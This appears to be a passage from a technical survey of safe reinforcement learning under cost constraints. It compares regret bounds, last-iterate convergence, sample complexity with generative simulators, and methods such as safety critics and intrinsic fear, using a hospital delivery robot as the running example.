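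The bound becomes more useful for long runs. If R grows no faster than K^α for some α below 1, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by ε is at most of order K^(α−1)/ε, which tends to zero as K grows. Müller and colleagues use this to explain in what sense an algorithm with sublinear strong regret is safe during learning. No such bound holds for weak regret, since run A has zero weak regret and breaks the limit in half its episodes.

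They also describe how to go from nearly safe to safe by training with a slightly lower limit, say 20 where the real one is 25. Any policy that costs more than 25 then exceeds the lower limit by at least 5, so at most R/5 episodes can break the real limit, where R is the strong regret against 20. For long runs, the margin can shrink towards zero in proportion to K^((α−1)/2), and the share of unsafe episodes still tends to zero.

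A regret bound does not identify which episodes are safe. For example, a run could exceed the limit by 25 in every episode whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and be safe in all the others. Its strong regret after K episodes would be about 25√K, and √K is the best growth rate that theorists hope for. Only 31 of the first 1,000 episodes would violate the limit, but the violations would never stop, and an engineer who halted training at episode 961 would install an unsafe policy.

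Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection to regret as a measure in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*. Drawing on earlier work by Dann and colleagues, they note that an algorithm with optimal regret may still make infinitely many mistakes of any size. So a policy drawn at random from a long run with low strong regret is probably nearly safe, but the run's last policy has no such assurance unless the theorem provides one separately.

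### Adding friction

A pendulum comes to rest if there is friction. Müller and colleagues add something similar to the two updates, following an idea that Ding and colleagues had used for problems with a single constraint. The policy earns a small bonus for randomness, of size −τ · log π_k(a|s) at each step, and the price shrinks slightly at every update:

π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp(η · Q_k^τ(s, a))

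λ_{k+1} = (1 − ητ) · λ_k + η · (J_c(π_k) − d), kept between 0 and λ_max

Q_k^τ is the earlier score with the bonus included, and τ sets the strength of this regularisation. The bonus makes rarely chosen actions more attractive, which stops the policy from committing fully to one route. Shrinking the Lagrange multiplier at every step damps its movement. Together, the bonus and the shrinkage give the problem a unique equilibrium, which the policy and multiplier approach.

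The resting point is slightly wrong, however. When the price has stopped changing, the second line gives

J_c(π) = d + τλ

so the policy exceeds the limit by τλ. For the hospital robot with τ = 0.1, the price settles just under 0.5 and the expected cost at about 4.05, where the limit is 4. A smaller τ reduces this error but also the friction, and the steps must shrink with it. In this example the swings die out only if η is below roughly 0.0125.

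The general theorem reflects the same tradeoff. Müller and colleagues bound a measure of how far the current policy and price are from their resting point. The starting distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per update, leaving an error proportional to η/τ. If τ is proportional to ε² and η to ε⁶, then after on the order of ε⁻¹⁰ updates, the latest policy comes within ε of the best safe reward and exceeds no limit by more than ε. Halving ε thus multiplies the required updates by about a thousand. When the latest policy itself approaches the safe optimum, as it does here, the property is called last-iterate convergence.

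That theorem assumes the algorithm can compute the exact expected reward and cost of any policy, for instance because it knows the model of the environment. For an unknown environment, Müller and colleagues replace the exact values with estimates from experience and add a bonus for state-action pairs the agent has seldom tried, which makes the estimates optimistic so that the agent explores. They prove that strong regret then grows no faster than K^0.93 for both reward and violation. This was the first sublinear bound on strong regret for an efficient primal-dual algorithm in an unknown CMDP.

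An exponent of 0.93 is close to 1, so the bound is weak. Halving the average violation it allows would take more than 16,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many if the bound grew as √K.

The algorithm does better in practice, at least on a small scale. Müller and colleagues generated a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made the constraint conflict with the reward, since a constraint that is easy to satisfy produces no oscillation. They tried six configurations of each algorithm and reported the best one, averaged over five runs. The standard algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout, while the regularised algorithm's oscillations died down.

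The standard algorithm had lower weak regret, but the regularised one had lower strong regret. As the pendulum picture suggests, changing the learning rate made the standard algorithm oscillate faster or slower but did not reduce the size of its swings. With the settings from the theorem, the regularised algorithm would have needed very many episodes to show an advantage, so the published curves use settings chosen by experiment. The curves are therefore better evidence for the idea of regularisation than for the exponent in the regret bound.

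### A guarantee for every accuracy at once

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee concerns the output of learning more directly than a regret bound does. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a policy within ε of the optimum after a known number of episodes. Engineers choose ε in advance. According to Kitamura and colleagues, existing PAC algorithms for CMDPs stop learning once they have found such a policy, so they never get closer to the optimum.

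Kitamura and colleagues use a stricter condition from Dann and colleagues, uniform-PAC. Imagine that training never ends, and count all episodes in which the policy exceeds the limit by more than ε. Make a second count of those in which its reward is more than ε below the best safe reward. The algorithm is uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, both counts stay below

F(1/ε, ln(1/δ), size of the problem)

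for every ε > 0 simultaneously, where F is a polynomial. The run with violations at the square numbers fails, because its count is infinite for any ε below 25.

Unlike the bound from the Markov argument, F does not depend on K. A strong-regret bound of order √K allows up to order √K/ε bad episodes, and this number grows with K. Under uniform-PAC, the number of bad episodes is finite for every ε, so violations of that size eventually stop and the latest policy converges to the safe optimum.

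Uniform-PAC implies a regret bound, though regret bounds do not imply uniform-PAC. Kitamura and colleagues prove that their algorithm has counts of order C·ε⁻⁷, where C depends on the problem. If the first K episodes are sorted by violation, worst first, at least j episodes have a violation as large as the j-th, so the j-th violation is at most about (C/j)^(1/7). Summing these bounds over j from 1 to K gives a strong violation regret of order K^(6/7), which improves on K^0.93. At this rate, halving the average violation takes 128 times as many episodes.

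Three changes to the standard algorithm make this possible. The new algorithm uses the same regularisation as Müller and colleagues, but τ and η shrink during training, so the error in the resting point disappears. Its exploration bonus fades fast enough for a run of unlimited length, whereas earlier bonuses depended on a planned number of episodes. The algorithm learns online without being given the rules for how actions change the state, although Kitamura and colleagues assume for simplicity that the reward and constraint functions are known.

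Müller and colleagues remark that their proof also shows last-iterate convergence online, yet Kitamura and colleagues list the same algorithm as lacking it. They seem to mean different kinds of convergence. Müller and colleagues fix τ and η before training according to the planned run length K, so a longer planned run ends closer to the optimum, but any single run keeps a fixed error however long it continues. This weaker form of convergence may be good enough for a hospital that plans one run and installs the resulting policy.

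Kitamura and colleagues tested their algorithm on a random CMDP with 30 states, three actions and ten steps, where it converged quickly. The policy oscillated without regularisation, learned slowly with the older bonus, and settled on a slightly wrong solution with fixed τ and η. Their curves come from a single run, though they report similar results with other random seeds.

Even a uniform-PAC guarantee only describes what training converges to, so the engineers can't use it to decide when to stop training and install the robot in a hospital. F limits how many bad episodes there are, but the last of them could still come late. F is also enormous because it grows with the 25th power of the episode length, which contributes a factor of 10²⁵ for the ten-step problem in the experiment.

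### Sharper bounds and what they assume

Efroni and colleagues showed in 2020 that strong regret of order √K is possible, but their method solves a large linear program in every episode. The 2023 paper by Müller and colleagues achieved the same order with a Lagrangian method, but under the strong assumption that the algorithm is given, at the start, a policy known to be safe and the margin by which that policy stays inside the limit.

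Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, removed the need for a known safe policy. In each episode, the penalty weight on cost is zero if an optimistic estimate of the policy's cost is within the limit, and a fixed high value otherwise. The high value is large enough that no unsafe policy can score better than the best safe one. The policy update comes from a method for environments whose rewards may change arbitrarily, so it can handle a weight that jumps rather than changing gradually. The method achieves √K for both strong regrets, learning online from the rewards and costs along the agent's own path.

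The Lagrange multiplier in Stradi and colleagues' algorithm jumps between two values, so there is no reason to expect the policy to settle, and they do not claim last-iterate convergence. Their algorithm has the better regret bound, but we know less about its final policy than about the final policy of the algorithm with the K^(6/7) bound.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, achieve both low violation regret and a safe last policy by adding a safety margin to the regularised scheme. In the hospital example, regularisation with τ = 0.1 led to a cost about 0.05 above the limit. If the algorithm is given a limit of 3.9, the cost settles at about 3.95, which is below the real limit of 4.

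Their margin and their τ both shrink in proportion to t^(−1/6), where t is the episode number. The violation in episode t is at most

max(0, error_t − margin_t)

where the error comes from regularisation, optimisation and incomplete knowledge of the environment. Zuo and colleagues choose the margin so that it shrinks no faster than any part of the error. After an initial phase it covers the error completely, and the strong violation regret stops growing except for logarithmic factors. The reward pays for this. Each episode loses an amount of order t^(−1/6), which adds up to a strong reward regret of order K^(5/6).

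They prove that after on the order of ε⁻⁴ · log(1/ε) episodes, the last policy has exactly zero violation and a reward within order ε of the optimum. This second theorem uses a small fixed margin in place of the shrinking one. In their experiments on random CMDPs with 20 states, their algorithm kept violations near zero while the method of Kitamura and colleagues oscillated, but their algorithm had slightly worse reward regret when the limit was fixed. They also had to multiply the theoretical margin by 10⁻⁵ because the original was too cautious to be practical, so the experiments don't test the margin that the proof relies on.

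Lu and colleagues instead stop the oscillation with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the limit. In the hospital example with λ = 0.5, the shortcut, the detour and every mix of them have the same score, so the ordinary method never settles. With the squared term, the even mix scores best. Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy comes within ε of the optimum after on the order of ε⁻⁶ policy-gradient evaluations. The theorem concerns optimisation and does not bound the violations of an agent that has to explore.

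The results differ as much in what the algorithm must know as in their rates. The third column gives the growth of strong violation regret.

| Result | Learning setting | Strong violation regret | Last policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2024, first theorem | Known model | No bound stated | Within ε after order ε⁻¹⁰ updates |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024, second theorem | Online | K^0.93 | Closer to the optimum for longer planned runs |
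| Kitamura and colleagues | Online, reward and constraint functions known | K^(6/7) | Converges to the safe optimum |
| Stradi and colleagues | Online | √K | No guarantee stated |
| Zuo and colleagues | Online | Nearly constant | No violation after enough episodes |
| Lu and colleagues | Policy gradients available, no exploration | No bound stated | Within ε after order ε⁻⁶ gradient evaluations |

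Calling the four algorithms "online" is slightly generous, because each has settings that depend on the slack, meaning how far inside the limit some policy can stay. Engineers wouldn't know the slack in an unknown environment beforehand, so they would have to estimate it or guess low.

The newest bounds, in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), are for a simpler problem in which an algorithm picks one of several controllers in each round, given some information about the situation. The paper proves bounds of order √K for violation and reward regret, both without cancellation. It also shows that an unsafe policy's reward can exceed the best safe policy's by at most the optimal Lagrange multiplier times the amount by which the unsafe policy exceeds the limit. The hospital's shortcut reaches this maximum. It is 4 over the limit, the optimal multiplier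 is 0.5, and its reward of 10 is 2 more than the best safe reward of 8.

Most of these proofs require a list of all states and actions. Lu and colleagues extend theirs to a simple class of parameterised policies, and report results comparable to those of PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on the simulated robots of Safety-Gymnasium. None of the theorems cover the neural networks that control those robots, so engineers still have to measure the cost of the final policy.

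## Finding a safe policy when simulated violations are free

The online algorithms behind these regret bounds observe only what happens along the agent's own path, so they can learn about a dangerous state only after the agent enters it. In a simulator, engineers can place the robot directly in front of the emergency lifts, let it try an action, note where it ends up and repeat this as often as they like. Theorists call a simulator that allows this for every state and action a generative model. Their analysis counts every query to the model equally, whether or not the robot enters the hazard zone, and requires only the returned policy to be safe.

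### From queries to a policy

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many queries this takes. Their constraint keeps a total above a threshold, but the results also apply to costs if the signs are reversed. They discount the future, weighting a reward or cost t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which serves as the episode length. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, as in one of the hospital robot's delivery rounds.

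Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Query every pair of state and action N times and record how often each next state follows. These frequencies form an estimated model of the environment.
2. Add a tiny random amount to every reward, and move the cost limit slightly, from d to d′.
3. Inside the estimated model, find the best policy for reward minus λ times cost, adjust λ, and repeat this T times.
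4. Return the mixture policy of all T policies.

The algorithm makes all its queries in step 1, before it has any policy to follow, and it queries the hazard zone exactly as often as an empty corridor. The Lagrange multiplier may still oscillate in step 3, and many of the T policies may be unsafe, but the algorithm only computes these policies and never runs them. Weak violation regret matters only in that computation, where it determines the violation of the mixture.

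The random amounts in step 2 are included for the proof. A policy that looks best on a limited sample of data is often worse than it looks. Because the random amounts make one action clearly best in each state and the algorithm rounds λ to a finite grid, Vaswani and colleagues can bound the estimation error for every policy that step 3 can produce.

### The price of zero violation

The returned policy can meet one of two standards. Under relaxed feasibility, its reward must be within ε of the best safe reward and its cost may exceed the limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, the reward condition is the same but the cost may not exceed the limit at all. With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the following numbers of queries are enough to succeed with high probability:

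relaxed feasibility: S · A / ((1−γ)³ · ε²)

strict feasibility: S · A / ((1−γ)⁵ · ε² · ζ²)

Here ζ is the slack, or how far inside the limit the safest policy stays. The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem without a cost limit, so the limit makes the problem almost no harder if a small violation is acceptable. The strict figure is larger by a factor of (1/((1−γ)ζ))². Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this factor in the worst case.

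Suppose the simulated hospital has 1,000 states and five actions, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. The hospital robot's slack is 4, since the limit is 4 and the detour adds nothing toward it. The other rows show the effect of more or less slack.

| Slack ζ | Queries, relaxed | Queries, strict | Strict divided by relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 billion | 20 billion | 4 |
| 4 | 5 billion | 3.1 trillion | 625 |
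| 1 | 5 billion | 50 trillion | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 5 billion | 5,000 trillion | 1,000,000 |

These figures show how the bounds grow, but they aren't estimates of how long a real project would take. Even the relaxed figure is 500 times the 10 million steps used to train the smaller Safety Gym robots, though those robots had no guarantee. The figures also omit constants, and including the ones in the proofs would widen the gap between the two standards by another factor of about 2,500.

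The difference comes from which way the algorithm moves the limit. For relaxed feasibility, it loosens the limit to d + 3ε/8, because estimation errors might otherwise make the best safe policy look unsafe. Step 3 can then add an error of ε/4 and the estimated model another 3ε/8, so the total excess over d can reach ε. The hospital robot could end up with an expected cost of 5.

For strict feasibility the algorithm tightens the limit to d − Δ, with

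Δ = ε · (1−γ) · ζ / 40

(The theorem has 20 where its proof has 40, but this slip does not affect the growth rate.) Step 3 can add at most Δ/5 to the cost and the estimated model at most 4Δ/5, so the true cost stays within d. In the hospital, Δ is 0.001, so the algorithm aims for a cost of 3.999, and its model has to predict the cost of the returned policy to within 0.0008 hazard steps per round. Under relaxed feasibility, an error of 0.375 would be small enough. Since the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries, the extra accuracy requires far more queries.

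A larger Δ would need fewer queries but could sacrifice too much reward. Suppose the best safe policy has a cost exactly at the limit. The robot can reduce its cost by Δ by switching to the safest possible policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of its rounds. In the worst case, the safest policy earns nothing, so each switch loses the full 1/(1−γ) that a policy could earn. The loss is then Δ/(ζ(1−γ)), and keeping it within ε requires a Δ of at most ε(1−γ)ζ. Costs must be estimated to this accuracy, and replacing ε with ε(1−γ)ζ in the relaxed bound gives the strict bound.

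The hospital is far from the worst case. Its detour still earns 6, so lowering the limit by a full hazard step would reduce the best reward only from 8 to 7.5. In the worst problem with the same slack, the same change could reduce it by 25. Engineers who knew this could choose a much larger margin and would need far fewer queries.

Vaswani and colleagues also show how to estimate an unknown slack to within a factor of two. In the hospital this takes on the order of 310 million extra queries, which is few compared with the other queries. An online learner would have to try out policies to find the slack, and bear the consequences.

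The guarantee of strict feasibility also applies only to the mixture policy, and the theorem does not establish last-iterate convergence. A hospital that draws one policy from the mixture and keeps it could still install a robot that always takes the shortcut.

### Several limits, large problems and endless tasks

Three papers from 2025 extend these results, and in all of them the bound is larger when no violation is allowed. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) proves that with m limits, the relaxed bound grows in proportion to m and the strict bound in proportion to m³. If a hospital sets separate limits for blocked lifts, noise at night and near-collisions, the relaxed bound is 3 times as large as it would be with one limit, and the strict bound is 27 times as large.

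These are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might need less. Buckley and colleagues list an older method for relaxed feasibility. Its bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of limits, but with the square of the number of states.

A list of states is hopeless for a robot with cameras. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, assume instead that a fixed number q of known features describes each situation, and that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in these features. The algorithm then queries only a small set of state-action pairs, about as many as there are features, chosen so that they represent all the others. The bounds are

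relaxed feasibility: q² / ((1−γ)⁴ · ε²)

strict feasibility: q² / ((1−γ)⁶ · ε² · ζ²)

The number of states has disappeared, but the ratio between the two standards is the same as before.

Liu and colleagues also bound the lost reward and the violation under each standard, given the same data. Let f be an upper bound on the errors in planning and in evaluating policies. Relaxed feasibility loses at most 4f of reward and exceeds the limit by at most 6f. Strict feasibility never exceeds the limit but can lose up to 16f/(ζ(1−γ)) of reward. With f = 0.01 and the hospital's slack, relaxed feasibility loses at most 0.04 of reward and exceeds the limit by at most 0.06, while strict feasibility can lose up to 4. That is half of the best safe reward, so a hospital with limited data might reasonably prefer the small violation.

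Some robots never finish an episode. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study the average reward and cost per step over an unlimited time. Their bounds are

relaxed feasibility: S · A · (B + H) / ε²

strict feasibility: S · A · (B + H) / (ε² · ζ²)

where B limits how long the system takes to settle into the states that it keeps returning to, and H measures how much the starting state matters in the long run. The slack is now an amount per step. The hospital's 4 hazard steps per 100 become 0.04, and 1/0.04² is 625, the same factor as in the table. Lower bounds in the paper show that the factor 1/ζ² is unavoidable, although the part that involves B holds only for algorithms that query every pair equally often.

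Wei and colleagues note that with one limit, the best mixture needs at most two deterministic policies, like the random choice between shortcut and detour in the hospital example. In their setting, the robot draws one policy from the mixture and follows it forever.

Real simulators are often less flexible than a generative model. A physics simulator can usually save a state and return to it later, but constructing an arbitrary state may be hard. Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024), in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs*, therefore let the algorithm restart only from states it has already visited. Their algorithm still achieves strict feasibility, under a weaker assumption about the features than Liu and colleagues make. The number of queries grows like ε⁻³, so halving ε takes eight times as many queries, compared with four times under the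 other bounds.

All of these theorems assume that the simulator matches the deployment environment. Liu and colleagues cite CARLA, a driving simulator, as an example of one that only approximates the real task. A strict guarantee for CARLA would therefore cover only simulated roads.

### What it costs to explore safely

An algorithm with a generative model can investigate the most dangerous action first. To see what it would lose by exploring cautiously, suppose a robot can take two routes and each round lasts 1,000 steps. Route A has a known expected cost of 20, and the limit is 25. Nobody has tried route B, whose cost could be anything up to 1,000. The engineers want 100 trials of B before they decide.

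If violations are free, this takes 100 episodes. If the expected cost must stay within the limit in every episode, the learner has to allow for the worst. When it takes B with probability p, the limit requires

20 · (1 − p) + 1,000 · p ≤ 25

and so p can be at most 5/980, or about 0.5 per cent. On average the learner tries B once in 196 episodes, and 100 trials take about 19,600 episodes.

A rule that lets cautious episodes offset unsafe ones requires the same total number of rounds. In the worst case, each trial of B is 975 over the limit and each round on A is 5 under it. After 100 trials, the robot needs 19,500 rounds on A to bring its weak violation regret back to zero, or 19,600 rounds in all. The rule's only advantage is that the robot can do the trials first and compensate afterwards.

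A learner can go faster if it uses the results of its trials instead of always assuming the worst. Suppose B's cost turns out to be about 10 in each trial. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then gives 10 + 1,224/√n as a 95 per cent upper limit on B's expected cost after n trials. After 25 trials this limit is about 255, and p can rise to 2 per cent. Adding up the waiting times gives roughly 4,500 episodes for the 100 trials, which is 45 times as many as in a simulator where violations are free. The learner needs somewhat more episodes if it corrects for checking the limit so often.

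| Rule during training | Episodes for 100 trials of B |
|---|---|
| Violations are free | 100 |
| Limit holds in every episode; learner updates its estimate and B is cheap | About 4,500 |
| Limit holds in every episode; learner always assumes the worst | About 19,600 |
| No single episode may risk exceeding the limit | Impossible |

In the last row, the learner never identifies B as safe. If B also brings more reward, every robot the hospital installs will be worse than it could have been, only because training avoided harm to simulated patients.

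The number of episodes needed depends heavily on what the engineers know beforehand. If they knew that B's cost was at most 50, p could be as high as 1/6, and a learner that always assumed the worst case would need only 600 episodes.

### Low regret and the final recommendation

A theorem about bandits describes a similar conflict more generally. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward from it. Cumulative regret measures performance during learning. It is the sum, over all rounds, of the difference between the best arm's average reward and that of the chosen arm. After n rounds the learner recommends one arm, and simple regret measures only the quality of that recommendation, as the difference between the best arm's average reward and the recommended arm's.

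Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2009), in *Pure Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits Problems*, proved that the two goals require different kinds of exploration. They give the details in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (2008). Suppose an algorithm guarantees that its expected cumulative regret grows no faster than some function g(n), whatever the arms are. Then for any three or more arms with distinct success rates below 100 per cent, there is some order of the arms for which

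expected simple regret ≥ (gap / 2) · exp(−D · g(n))

where the gap is the difference between the two best arms and D is a constant that depends on the arms. A smaller g makes the right-hand side larger, so a better guarantee for the learning phase forces a worse one for the recommendation. The order of the arms has to appear in the theorem because an algorithm that always picks the first arm would be perfect whenever that arm happened to be the best.

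The reason is that an arm that succeeds half the time may fail in each of its first few trials. An algorithm with low cumulative regret cannot keep testing an arm that looks useless, because in some other problem the arm really would be useless. Cumulative regret over n rounds grows at best like ln n, which allows only about ln n trials of a bad arm. If the algorithm tries the unlucky arm nine times in 10,000 rounds, the chance that all nine trials fail is 1 in 512. An algorithm that divides 10,000 rounds equally among three arms tries each one over 3,000 times, and the chance that every trial of this arm fails is practically zero.

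Simple regret can therefore shrink exponentially with n under equal exploration, but at best like a power of 1/n when cumulative regret grows like ln n. The 2012 survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* also describes Successive Rejects, which discards one arm after each phase and comes within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable simple regret.

A learner with low cumulative regret can still make a good recommendation. If it recommends each arm with probability equal to the arm's share of the n rounds, its expected simple regret is the cumulative regret divided by n. This is the bandit version of the mixture policy. The theorem shows only that a learner free to ignore cumulative regret can eventually do much better.

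Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the choice with two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, the patients themselves need a cure, so every wrong treatment matters. A cosmetics company tests several formulas for a cream before it sells one, and its customers care only about the formula on sale. The idea for the paper came from programs that play Go, which simulate many possible games before each move. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and simulating a hazard step in the hospital likewise takes no more than simulating a safe step.

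The theorem is about reward and only partly carries over to cost. It can apply directly when each trial either causes an accident or does not, the aim is to find the safest option, and no option is completely free of accidents. Avoiding an accident then counts as the reward, and the cumulative regret is the expected number of accidents beyond those the safest option would have caused. An algorithm that guarantees few extra accidents in training therefore has a weaker guarantee of finding the safest option.

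Violation regret is different because it counts cost above the limit rather than cost above that of the safest option. A learner can try every option whose cost is below the limit any number of times, and compare their rewards, without adding to its strong violation regret. The conflict remains for options that might exceed the limit, such as route B. The evidence for this remaining conflict is the arithmetic of the two routes, since the theorem doesn't cover cost limits or policies in environments with many states.

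### When a restricted search is still worthwhile

Even if simulated violations do no harm, simulation usually takes computing time. A detailed simulation of a crowd of visitors could take minutes per round, and a collision may take longer to compute than an empty corridor. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues also has to solve planning problems. Under strict feasibility, the number of these problems in step 3 grows like 1/((1−γ)⁶ζ⁴ε²), which for the hospital is about 3.9 billion, before constants.

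When the number of simulated rounds is limited, an algorithm designed for low cumulative regret can give a better recommendation than equal exploration. Bubeck and colleagues show this in theory and in simulations for small and moderate numbers of rounds. If the hospital has 1,000 candidate routes and can run 3,000 simulated rounds, equal exploration tries each route three times, so most rounds go to poor routes. A low-regret algorithm concentrates on the promising routes much sooner. Equal exploration gives the better recommendation only in the long run, and the project may end before then.

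Prior knowledge is another good reason to search less. The tabular bounds grow in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. If the floor plan shows that 2,000 of the hospital's 5,000 pairs lie in stairwells that no delivery route can use, leaving them out reduces the strict figure from 3.1 to 1.9 trillion queries. The lower bound applies to algorithms without this information, so the reduction doesn't contradict it.

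In both cases the engineers restrict the search to save computing time, and simulated harm is irrelevant to the decision. They lose nothing by skipping route B if they know it ends in a stairwell, but if they skip it only because it might be dangerous, they save 100 simulated rounds and may miss the best route in the building.

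## What a policy learns from violations in training

The 100 simulated trials of route B harm nobody, but the learning algorithm adjusts the policy after them, so they can still affect how the robot behaves once the hospital installs it. The effect depends on how the algorithm uses each violation. A penalty teaches the robot to avoid the hazard, though it can later unlearn this. If the simulator gives a reward for the violation, training makes the violation more frequent.

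### Learning to avoid a hazard by entering it

PPO, TRPO and CPO collect a batch of experience with the current policy, update the policy and then discard the batch. In the Safety Gym experiments with Point and Car, a batch was 30,000 steps. Suppose the hospital robot has improved until it enters the hazard zone on only one step in 100,000. About three batches in four would then contain no steps in the zone, so those updates would have no violations to learn from.

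Ray and colleagues conclude that such methods cannot reduce cost regret beyond a certain point. The methods are model-free, meaning that they don't learn to predict how the environment will respond, and they don't store past experience in a replay buffer for later updates. They therefore have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. That is a serious defect on a real hospital floor, but repeated violations are acceptable in a simulator, where a very low cost rate may even mean that the robot has little recent experience of the hazard.

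Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, let the robot fail where failure is tolerable and store the lesson in a separate neural network, the safety critic. The critic estimates how likely the robot is to fail later if it takes action a in state s. It needs only a signal I(s) that is 1 in a failure state, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the critic until it approximately satisfies

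Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. After a fall, the estimated danger spreads back to the steps that led up to it, and γ_safe determines how far. With the default γ_safe of 0.7, a fall that is certain to happen six steps later counts as 0.7⁶, or about 0.12. That is above the default threshold ε of 0.1, so the robot rejects the action. At seven steps the figure is 0.08 and the action passes. A robot that needs eight steps to stop would get its warning too late.

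The method has two phases:

1. In pre-training, the robot learns an easier or less dangerous task together with the critic. It favours actions whose estimated risk is just below ε, because these provide the most information about where safe behaviour ends.
2. In fine-tuning, the robot learns a new task. At every step it samples several actions, discards those with an estimated risk above ε and chooses among the rest. If none remains, it takes the least risky one.

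The critic's estimates also depend on what the robot did after each action. Early in training the policy is nearly random, so a careful step is often followed by a careless one and a fall. A critic trained on all these episodes would rate the careful step as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on episodes in which it already restricts the robot's actions. The number of falls in training doesn't by itself determine whether the critic will be useful or overcautious.

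The method was tested on three simulated tasks. A four-legged robot learned to run at 0.3 metres per second in pre-training and at 0.4 in fine-tuning. It fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning the faster gait, and about three times as often without the critic. In a navigation task with two lava pits, the fall rate was 1 per cent. A five-fingered hand rotating a cube dropped it less often with this method than with any other, but rotated it better without the critic.

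If the hospital also does its fine-tuning in simulation, avoiding falls there benefits nobody. But the engineers could install the critic along with the final policy, as a filter that blocks risky actions in the real corridors. The violations in pre-training would then still be useful after training, because the critic learned from them. An algorithm that avoided the hazard zone from the start would have a lower cost rate but a less informed critic.

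Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the discounted risk of failure below ε, under assumptions they did not rely on in their experiments. The critic must be exact, a safe action must always exist, and any action that can lead directly to a failure must do so with a probability above ε. The pre-training data must also cover every state and action that comes up later. If the data include no examples of a robot squeezed between two trolleys, the critic's estimate of the risk in that situation has no sound basis. Srinivasan and colleagues leave such unfamiliar situations to future work.

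### Forgetting a danger that no longer appears

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found that a deep Q-network (DQN) keeps returning to catastrophes it had already learned to avoid, even though it has a replay buffer. A DQN uses a neural network to estimate the future reward of every action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

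This happens because the robot's success changes its training data. While the buffer contains falls, the network gives low values to actions near the edge, and the robot stays away. New, safe experience then pushes the falls out of the buffer. Further updates fit the network only to safe states, but they also change the values near the edge, because the same parameters determine both. Those values can drift upwards until the robot falls again. A large penalty for falling doesn't help, since it leaves the buffer together with the fall. A method that keeps a table with a separate entry for each state avoids this problem, because an entry doesn't change until the robot returns to that state.

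A bigger buffer only slows the process. If a robot falls 1,000 times in its first 100,000 steps, falls make up 1 per cent of its experience. After 10 million steps without another fall, they make up 0.01 per cent. If each update uses a random sample of 100 steps, only about one update in 100 then includes a fall.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. The player's position on a hill is a number between 0 and 1, and each turn moves the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise. The reward equals the position, so it rises towards the right-hand edge, but a player who passes either edge falls off. The DQN soon learned to avoid falling, but with more training it began to move right every turn, which takes a player from the middle over the edge in about 50 turns. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN eventually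 had catastrophes at a constant rate, although a perfect policy would never drop the pole.

During the good phase, Adventure Seeker's cost curve is flat at zero. The values near the edge could already be drifting, but the curve cannot show this until the player goes there. A falling cost curve shows that the robot has stopped meeting the danger, but the robot may still have lost the ability to deal with it.

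The remedy that Lipton and colleagues propose is a second network, the fear model F, which predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps. It has its own two stores, one for states that preceded a catastrophe and one for safe states. Half of each training sample comes from either store, so danger never becomes rare in its data. The DQN then learns from the target

r + max Q(s′, a′) − φ · F(s′)

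where r is the reward, the maximum is over the next action a′, and φ sets the strength of the fear. In Adventure Seeker, with k = 5 and φ = 40, all agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the DQN its past catastrophes more often, without a fear model, and this did not improve on the ordinary version.

The fear model must detect danger early enough for the agent to avoid it. With a small k in Cart-Pole, some agents survived for millions of steps while others had many catastrophes. In the bad runs, the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore raised k to 20. They also tried three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with a fear model lost fewer lives and scored more points. In Seaquest, it scored more but lost lives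 at a similar rate, and the researchers suspect it was trading lives for points.

In theory, fear reduces the average reward per step by at most φ · ε, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends a share ε of its time in the danger zone. This loss is small when the best policy almost never approaches the danger. But the coin-toss policy spends 4 per cent of its steps in the hazard zone, so with φ = 40 the bound would be at least 1.6, more than any possible reward. The guarantee is therefore useless for a hospital that wants its robot to use up an allowance of hazard steps.

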